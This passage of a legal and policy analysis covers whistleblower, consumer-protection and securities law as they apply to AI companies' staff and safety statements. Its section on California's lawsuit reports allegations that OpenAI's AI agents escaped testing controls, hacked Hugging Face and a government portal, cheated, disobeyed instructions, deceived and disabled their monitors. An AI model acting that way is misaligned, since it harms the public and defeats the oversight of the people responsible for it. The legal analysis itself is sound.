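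Many other serious concerns fall outside both laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of when she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, and section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the launch was illegal. New York is an exception among the states because its law also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, even when no law is broken.

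### Securities law

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It can apply sooner than most whistleblower laws because the SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract even if the contract stopped nobody from reporting. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The former OpenAI staff who complained to the SEC in 2024 relied on this rule.

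Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. It covers staff at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and will cover staff at OpenAI and Anthropic once they list their shares. A researcher could use it if she believed her company was lying to investors about the safety of its models, but not if the company had told investors frankly that the models were dangerous.

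Small differences in wording have greatly affected which employees this law protects. The senators who wrote it complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covers employees of some contractors.

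Legal protection can depend just as much on who receives the information. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak financial controls. A federal appeals court held that section 806 did not protect them, because the statute lists federal agencies, Congress and supervisors but not the press. They might have been protected if they had sent the same information to a member of Congress.

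### When Europe protects a public warning

The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states put into national law, protects some public disclosures. A person may go public if she has already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. She may go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes that the public interest faces an imminent or manifest danger, that an authority would probably not deal with the problem, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees.

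Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer in Paris who knew that her company had ignored such a risk could report it to the authorities and, if they did nothing, post about it. If she posted only that Europe needed stricter laws, the directive would not protect her, because she would not be disclosing a breach. An American colleague could not rely on the directive just because the model was on sale in Europe.

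British law is more useful for dangers that are still legal. It covers information suggesting that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London does not have to identify a broken rule. To be protected if she goes public, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also usually have raised the matter already or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, though the law relaxes this condition for exceptionally serious failures.

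A British tribunal would still require facts. "We removed this safeguard last week" could qualify for protection, but "AI will probably kill us all" would not, unless the researcher supported it with specific information. British and American whistleblower laws are therefore little help to someone like Coxon, who said he had revealed no company secrets.

There are good reasons for making staff go to an authority first. A post describing a weakness in a model's safeguards may help attackers exploit it, and the employee cannot take it back if she is wrong. But an authority is a good substitute for the public only if it can understand the warning and has the power to act on it. A regulator may be unable to act on a danger if no law has been broken.

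### What 30 whistleblowers experienced

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some evidence on how whistleblowing works in practice. It covers a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on most cases, using news reports, interviews and academic work to record 58 details about each.

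Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the study gives ranges because some facts were unknown). Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half. Before they reported, at least 43% had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

Half of them first reported to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This suggests that many people look for a new audience when the first does not respond. US law protects them if they go from a manager to a regulator, but generally not if they then go to the public.

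The figures are a poor guide to how often AI staff would suffer retaliation. The lists contain famous people whose warnings were heard, and leave out those who gave up or went unnoticed. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and the most common field was intelligence, where leaking can be a serious crime. Beri and Baker acknowledge these problems, but point out that other research has also found that whistleblowers move towards outside recipients over time.

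### The proposed federal law

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or suitable people inside the company. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require a risk of 50 casualties or limit protection to staff with safety jobs.

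Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

Twenty-two campaign groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower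 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Gitau and colleagues, who are among the bill's most detailed critics, still want it to pass. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. They would instead protect a report of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does. They also point out that the bill covers neither breaches of state law, although states have passed most existing AI safety rules, nor researchers at outside evaluation groups, who may see a model's dangers first.

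Their other criticisms concern what AI staff stand to lose. Equity makes up roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to self-reported figures, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. A foreign researcher who loses her job could also lose her right to stay in the US. The bill would prevent companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who make protected reports. Unlike Rule 21F-17, it would not ban wording that deters staff from reporting.

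The bill would also leave public posts unprotected. Gitau and colleagues propose protection like the EU's, for staff who have tried other channels, reasonably believe those channels would be futile, or face an imminent and serious danger. Federal employees already have something close to a direct right to go public, though Gitau and colleagues call such a right unprecedented in the US. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting security on overnight flights. The law that protected him uses almost the same "substantial and specific danger" test as Grassley's bill, but does not limit such disclosures to a list of officials.

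The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

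## Government action against false statements about safety

Labour and whistleblower laws protect people who speak, while some other laws punish companies for false statements. The latter come closest to a rule on public statements that someone outside the company can enforce. They apply mostly to the company rather than its staff, and they work much better against false statements of fact than against forecasts or opinions about policy.

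| Law | What it forbids | Who can act | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders, with fines for breaking them |
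| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, people who lost money | Court orders and repayment; up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading consumers, including by breaking some codes | National authorities and courts | Orders and fines that vary by country |

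### The bans in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following the safety frameworks the law requires them to publish. The ban is not limited to advertisements or official reports, so it could cover an interview or a post on X.

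The law excuses a false or misleading statement if the speaker acted in good faith and the circumstances made the statement reasonable. An executive who sincerely called a model safe without looking at the test results might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns.

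California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on how serious the violation is and lets only the attorney general sue for it. The section mentions only large developers, so a smaller company that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty.

Anyone other than the attorney general who spots a false statement can do little more than report it. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that it was complying and that its safety framework had been ambiguously worded, according to Fortune (2026). State officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for having no systematic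 way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has nearly the same ban and the same exception. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the higher penalty for repeat violations and rules out private lawsuits. New York may be better prepared to enforce its ban. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will collect safety reports from developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

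### Could the bans encourage silence?

Critics of SB 53 worry that lawyers will tell executives and researchers to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, because a company that never mentions it cannot make a false statement about it. People with unpopular views face the greatest legal risk, because a court may be more likely to find a statement unreasonable if most experts disagreed with it at the time.

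The defence for people who speak honestly and carefully, which is the usual reply to this concern, probably does more to protect a company in court than to reassure a nervous press office. A company can use it only after the attorney general has started looking into a statement. The law also prevents large developers from staying silent altogether, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but lawyers can check a formal report far more easily than a researcher's posts.

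There is little sign so far that SB 53 has discouraged AI developers' staff from speaking publicly about risk. The law had been in force for more than eight months when Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of extinction and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

SB 53's ban also covers false statements that exaggerate risk. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable rules. If Anthropic had invented a dangerous test result for that purpose, California could sue, but Sacks himself would have no right to. The state would have to identify a false statement, because "fear-mongering" describes motive and tone, which SB 53 does not regulate.

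### How a published promise becomes enforceable

General consumer law covers more than catastrophic risks. Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal law of this kind, forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

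A voluntary promise can become binding once a company tells customers that it follows a certain practice, because doing something else can then deceive them. The FTC has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and against others that falsely claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' data. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

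California's Unfair Competition Law works in a similar way. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to a summary by the California Attorney General's Office. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can also use it against a business that has broken a different law.

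The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a rule specifically for voluntary codes. A trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code that it says it is bound by, if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational and the breach is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always unfair under the directive.

Suppose OpenAI published a staff conduct code promising that its researchers would discuss AI policy impartially. A one-sided post would break the code but would probably not violate any of these laws. Impartiality is hard to verify, and few people choose a chatbot based on how fairly its researchers discuss policy. A promise to publish the results of every safety test would be much easier to enforce, because business customers might rely on it. Even then, the authorities would normally pursue OpenAI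 for the false promise rather than the researcher who broke the code.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its AI misbehaves, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A court might be able to use that promise if the company concealed a serious incident from customers who had relied on it, because a prosecutor could compare the company's conduct with its own published standard.

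### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes it as a pledge to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The companies also agreed to call AI "superintelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Consumer law could hardly enforce this rule about public statements, because an executive who still writes "AI" isn't deceiving anyone.

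The safety pledge is more promising, although the phrase "safety systems" is too vague to support much of a case. Later commitments are more specific. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If a company missed the deadline and said so, it would have broken its word, but it would have deceived consumers only if it had never intended to comply. The case would be much stronger against a company that advertised an outside audit it had not commissioned.

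It is uncertain whether the FTC would bring such a case. The agency was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible deception and other harms to consumers, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) for records of safety incidents and marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency was interested in what the companies told the public. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the White House meeting on the day of the accord and sits on the administration's AI task force. If he chose not to act, consumers could not sue under section 5 themselves, though state attorneys general could still use state laws.

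### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, according to Reuters. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim is about unsafe testing, so California could win it without proving that OpenAI said anything false.

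California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office claims that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive because OpenAI had developed models that cheated, disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive their monitors.

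News reports attribute these assurances to OpenAI without naming an executive or researcher who made them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes, as background, an article in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that their first commitment was to build AI "in service of humanity". Their statement would be a weak basis for a deception claim because a court could not easily test whether it was true.

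News organisations have not reported a claim under SB 53. California could in principle rely on SB 53 through the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, but it had good reason to prefer a general claim under the same law, which avoids a dispute over SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". OpenAI's assurances about its test environment may not have been statements about that kind of risk, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far below SB 53's casualty threshold.

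California wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and repay money it gained unfairly. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement before trial could prevent much of that evidence from becoming public.

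OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also said it had found no other incident as severe. California disputes this and points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. No court has ruled on the allegations.

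Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these were the company's reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and a November research report that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press.

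A company that sees its researchers' findings quoted against it may approve fewer of them for publication. This is a better reason to worry that developers will publish less than anything in the wording of SB 53. But California also accuses OpenAI of secrecy, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A developer that reported its failures promptly and had never promised constant oversight would be much harder to sue for deception.

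### When a post counts as the company's statement

SB 53 has no rule for deciding when an employee's post is a statement by the developer, so a court would probably apply ordinary agency law. A company is generally responsible for a statement if it authorised the speaker, if its own conduct led listeners to reasonably believe it had, or if it adopted the statement afterwards.

Chief executives usually meet this test when they describe their company's operations, even on a personal website. If Amodei's account of Anthropic's delayed pretraining had been untrue, the company could hardly have argued that he was speaking only for himself.

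A junior engineer who posts with a disclaimer is at the other extreme, unless the company's official account shares the post approvingly. Hubinger is harder to place because he leads alignment work at Anthropic, so a reader could take his remark about the missing plan as an informed description of the company's position. If that remark were false, labelling his forecast as personal would do little to help Anthropic.

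This gives companies a reason to require disclaimers, as Google, Meta and SpaceX do in different forms. FTC guidance gives them another reason. Employees who praise their employer's products online should disclose where they work, but the agency has said it is unlikely to pursue a company over one "rogue" employee who ignored an adequate policy. A conduct code can therefore reduce a company's legal risk even if no outsider can enforce it against staff.

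Only large developers face penalties for false statements under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so these laws pose little risk to individuals. General consumer law can hold individuals liable. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeals court held that an executive could be liable under the Unfair Competition Law for deceptive sales practices that he took part in or knowingly allowed. The FTC can also pursue people who participated in a company's deception or had the authority to control it.

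The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, seeking to hold Altman personally liable. Its claims include deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to PPC Land, the statements at issue include LinkedIn advertisements that told parents ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". On 28 September the state asked for a temporary order against both defendants, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). California's own lawsuit named only two OpenAI entities but also listed 100 unidentified defendants, so the state may be able to add individuals later.

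These laws pose much less risk to a researcher who criticises her employer, because she is not the developer and is not selling anything. If she made a damaging false claim about the company, her main risk would be a defamation suit from the company.

### Facts, forecasts and policy opinions

"We tested this model for help with biological weapons" is a statement of fact, and the company's records can show whether it is true. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" is a forecast, which cannot be proved false in advance but may be dishonest if the speaker believes the risk is negligible. "Congress should require outside testing" is a policy opinion, which no record could prove true or false.

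The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for defamation in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). It held that calling a statement an opinion does not protect the speaker if the statement implies a false fact. An executive who said "In my opinion, our tests show the model is safe" would therefore be taking a risk if the company had run no tests. Researchers who give reasons for their forecasts help the public, but they also make more factual claims that others can check.

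First Amendment protection also depends on a statement's purpose. The amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, such as false advertising, but it gives much stronger protection to political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses all protection just because it is false.

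An AI company's essay about safety can be commercial and political at once. The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which an activist accused Nike of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made the statements in press releases and letters to university officials, during a public debate about globalisation. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the statements could still be commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers in order to protect its sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but then dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled.

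On that reasoning, California could probably treat OpenAI's assurances about its testing as commercial speech if OpenAI had aimed them partly at customers. The state would have far more trouble doing so with Amodei's argument that democratic countries should agree on common limits. Treating parts of the same essay differently is awkward, but otherwise a company could protect any false claim about its product by adding a paragraph about legislation.

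SB 53's ban is not limited to commercial speech, so a developer might challenge it as unconstitutional if the state applied it to a political debate. No court appears to have ruled on this. xAI has brought a First Amendment challenge to a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data (PPC Land). The case was before the Ninth Circuit by July 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). A broad win for xAI could threaten SB 53's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks. Without those frameworks, the state would have fewer official commitments to compare with what companies say.

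### Lobbying and testimony

The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the campaign, because the railways were trying to influence legislation. The railways' campaign is very close to what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing.

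Courts have since extended that protection to other laws. In *People ex rel. Gallegos v. Pacific Lumber* (2008), a district attorney used the Unfair Competition Law to sue a logging company for allegedly giving state officials false information about landslides. A California appeals court ruled against him, partly because the company had been petitioning the government. OpenAI or Anthropic would probably raise the same defence if California sued over a misleading memo to legislators. A false safety claim is therefore easier to punish in a sales brochure than in a lobbying document, even though the lobbying document may have more influence on the law.

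Lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The same law covers some statements to Congress, including those made to a committee during an investigation, and a witness who lies under oath can be charged with perjury. These laws apply to individuals, so a chief executive who broke them would face the penalty personally. But prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, which would be nearly impossible for a forecast about superintelligence.

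### What federal pre-emption would change

The proposed FRONTIER Act could pre-empt, or displace, state rules on frontier AI. Its effect on state action against false statements would depend on how broadly Congress worded it. A narrow provision might displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave general consumer law in place, so California could still pursue a case like the one against OpenAI, at least over deceptive marketing. A broader provision might also stop states from using consumer or nuisance law to control how companies test their models.

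Section 5 of the FTC Act would survive in either case because it is federal law, but fewer officials could act independently. A company that misleads the public about its models now risks action by the FTC and by the attorney general of every state where it does business. If Congress left enforcement to one federal agency, that agency's decision not to act could mean that no one enforces the law. Congress could reduce this problem by copying SB 53's ban into federal law and letting state attorneys general enforce it.

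The California Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI. Even some supporters of national rules may not want Congress to just copy California's SB 53. ARI's complaint about that law would apply equally to a federal version, because a ban on false safety claims is of limited use if nobody outside the company can check the claims.

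## Stock-market rules and company law as checks on executives

Companies owe honesty to investors as well as customers, and in 2026 two frontier developers sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private. Sam Altman said in September that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Hindustan Times, *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*).

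Listing on a stock exchange gives the SEC and the exchange more say over how a company's executives behave. A chief executive's post can also move a listed company's share price within minutes, and investors who lose money may sue. Most of the rules have little to do with opinions about AI policy.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can act | Could it cover an essay on AI policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
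| Regulation S-K Item 406 | Disclose a code of ethics for top executives, or explain its absence | SEC | No |
| Form 8-K Item 5.05 | Disclose waivers granted to those executives | SEC | Only if the code does |
| Nasdaq Rule 5610 | Adopt and publish a code for everyone in the company | Nasdaq | Only if the code does |
| Securities Act limits on offers | Avoid promoting shares outside the permitted documents | SEC, buyers of the shares | Yes, if it promotes the company around an offering |
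| Regulation FD | Release important news to all investors at once | SEC | Only the company news in it |
| Rule 10b-5 | Do not mislead investors | SEC, prosecutors, investors who traded | Only false or misleading statements that matter to investors |

### Codes of ethics and waivers

Under Item 406, a listed company must state in its annual report whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior finance officers, and explain why if it does not. Congress ordered this rule in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had a code, but its board had waived it so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company.

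The SEC defines a code of ethics as written standards reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and promote honest conduct, accurate disclosure, obedience to the law, accountability, and internal reporting of breaches. Honest conduct includes handling conflicts of interest ethically. The definition does not mention impartiality about public policy.

Item 5.05 gives a company four business days to disclose a waiver of the code for one of these executives. This includes implicit waivers, which the SEC defines as a company's failure to act within a reasonable time on a material breach that an executive officer knows about.

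Nasdaq's rule is broader, requiring a code that covers all directors, officers and employees. Only the board may approve waivers for directors and executive officers. The code must also include a way to enforce it, with clear and objective standards and a fair process for deciding whether someone broke it. Anthropic now needs a public code, but Nasdaq doesn't approve the wording. Its main sanctions are a public reprimand and delisting, which would hurt shareholders more than the executive.

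These rules would matter more if a company chose to restrict its executives' politics. Suppose Anthropic's code required executives to tell the board about political gifts that might conflict with their jobs, and its chief executive ignored the requirement. If the board did nothing, its inaction might be an implicit waiver that Anthropic had to disclose. The SEC could punish the company for failing to disclose the waiver, but not the executive for breaking the code.

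A company could avoid even this risk by leaving political gifts out of its code. A duty to be "balanced" would also be hard to reconcile with Nasdaq's requirement for objective standards.

### Speaking around a share offering

US law limits publicity before an offering so that investors rely on the prospectus, the document that describes the company and its risks. The limits are tightest before the company publicly files that document (Financial Samurai, *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*). When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it used a rule that lets companies disclose little more than the bare facts. If a company breaks these limits, the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

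Dario Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development during this period. *Growth-slowdown dynamics*, by Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues, reports that the essay unsettled Wall Street. Several investors told Hirsch and colleagues that Anthropic could keep growing even if it slowed some of its work. Even a call for the industry to slow down can advertise a company's models if it warns that they are dangerously powerful.

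The SEC does not appear to have objected, though it might have been stricter about an interview that praised the company. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before Google listed, and the company responded by adding the interview to its prospectus. The limits on public statements around a listing are temporary, but they give a cautious executive a reason to say nothing about policy for months.

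Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") forbids a listed company and its senior officials from giving important news to selected investors or analysts before the public. It rarely applies to researchers unless they regularly talk to investors. In 2012 Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC investigated but took no action. In 2013 it said that companies may release news on social media if they have told investors which accounts to watch, and that an executive's personal page probably would not qualify without such notice.

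Amodei's second essay raises the same issue. He published it on his personal website 11 days after the listing and used it to disclose Anthropic's delays in training and releasing models. If those facts were new and important to investors, Anthropic had to release them through a channel that investors knew to watch, and it may have done so. This requirement did not apply to his proposals for legislation.

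### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A speaker violates it only if they intended to deceive or, in most courts, were reckless about the truth. The rule also covers private companies, so OpenAI cannot lie to its investors. Only investors who bought or sold securities can bring a private case, so someone who voted for a bad law because of a false claim could not sue.

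A prospectus carries a stricter duty, because buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood without proving intent to deceive. Companies therefore describe risks at length. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could lead to new bioweapons and evolve beyond humans' ability "to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia University, told Hindustan Times that such disclosures limit a company's liability for fraud if a disaster occurs.

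In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. If a chief executive publishes an essay that is more alarming than the prospectus, investors might quote it after a disaster to show that the company's leaders had expected worse than they had disclosed. The company could reduce this risk by making the prospectus franker, but its lawyers may find it easier to ask the chief executive to write less.

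Securities law also addresses a suspicion that staff who speak publicly might profit by moving the share price. Trading on important inside information is illegal. Mint reports that Anthropic also requires most employees, after two early chances to sell, to use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. This makes it much harder to time a post about safety to suit a trade, but an employee still has an interest in laws that would raise the value of her shares over several years.

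### Why courts treat codes as aspirations

A shareholder might argue that a company commits fraud when it publishes a code that its chief executive is breaking. Courts have mostly rejected this argument.

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a union pension fund sued over the actions of Mark Hurd, HP's chief executive. HP had strengthened its code of conduct after an earlier scandal, and Hurd had publicly promoted its ethical standards. In 2010 a contractor accused him of sexual harassment. HP's investigation found no breach of its harassment policy but concluded that he had broken the code by hiding a personal relationship with her and filing inaccurate expense reports. He resigned, and the company lost about $10 billion in market value.

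The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case, reasoning that a code describes how people should behave and does not promise that they always will, so Hurd's conduct did not make it false. The court also found that reasonable investors would not treat the code as important information about how HP's executives were behaving. Because the SEC expects companies to publish codes, the judges feared that the opposite ruling could turn almost any corporate misconduct into securities fraud.

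In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied similar reasoning to a code about legal compliance. The insurer Cigna had bought a company that ran Medicare plans, and regulators repeatedly found problems with the plans. Meanwhile, Cigna wrote in its code that it was important for employees to act with integrity and follow the law, and told investors that it had policies for complying with the rules. In January 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its shares fell. The court called the statements in the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'", meaning talk too vague for investors to rely on.

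Courts make exceptions for specific promises in conduct codes. In 2018 a federal judge in New York let shareholders pursue a claim against Signet, a jewellery company that had stated in its code that it based employment decisions solely on merit. Female employees had accused its managers of demanding sex in return for promotions.

A promise that executives will discuss AI policy fairly would be closer to Cigna's than to Signet's. A statement that "our chief executive makes no political donations" would be specific enough to be false, though investors would still have to show that it mattered to them and that they lost money because of it. Because companies can avoid this risk by writing vaguely, the case law gives them a reason to adopt the codes that are hardest to enforce.

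### SEC v. Musk

The clearest case of an outside body requiring prior approval of an executive's posts began on 7 August 2018, when Elon Musk, then Tesla's chief executive and chairman, tweeted, "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." The shares closed about 11% higher that day. In September the SEC sued him for fraud, claiming that he had not agreed the price or other main terms with any investor. It asked the court to bar him from running any listed company.

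Two days later they settled, with Musk neither admitting nor denying the claims. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, and Tesla agreed to appoint two new independent directors. He also agreed to get Tesla's approval before publishing anything that contained, or reasonably could contain, information important to shareholders. A federal judge made these terms a court order, so breaking them could be contempt of court.

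In February 2019 Musk tweeted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. Hours later he corrected himself, saying he had meant the annual rate Tesla would reach by December. The SEC asked the judge to hold him in contempt and said he had not sought approval for a single tweet about Tesla since the policy began. Musk replied that he had only repeated public information. The judge told the two sides to negotiate, and in April they replaced the vague test with a list of topics. An experienced securities lawyer at Tesla now had to approve Musk's posts about subjects such as the company's finances, production figures, possible mergers and new lines of business.

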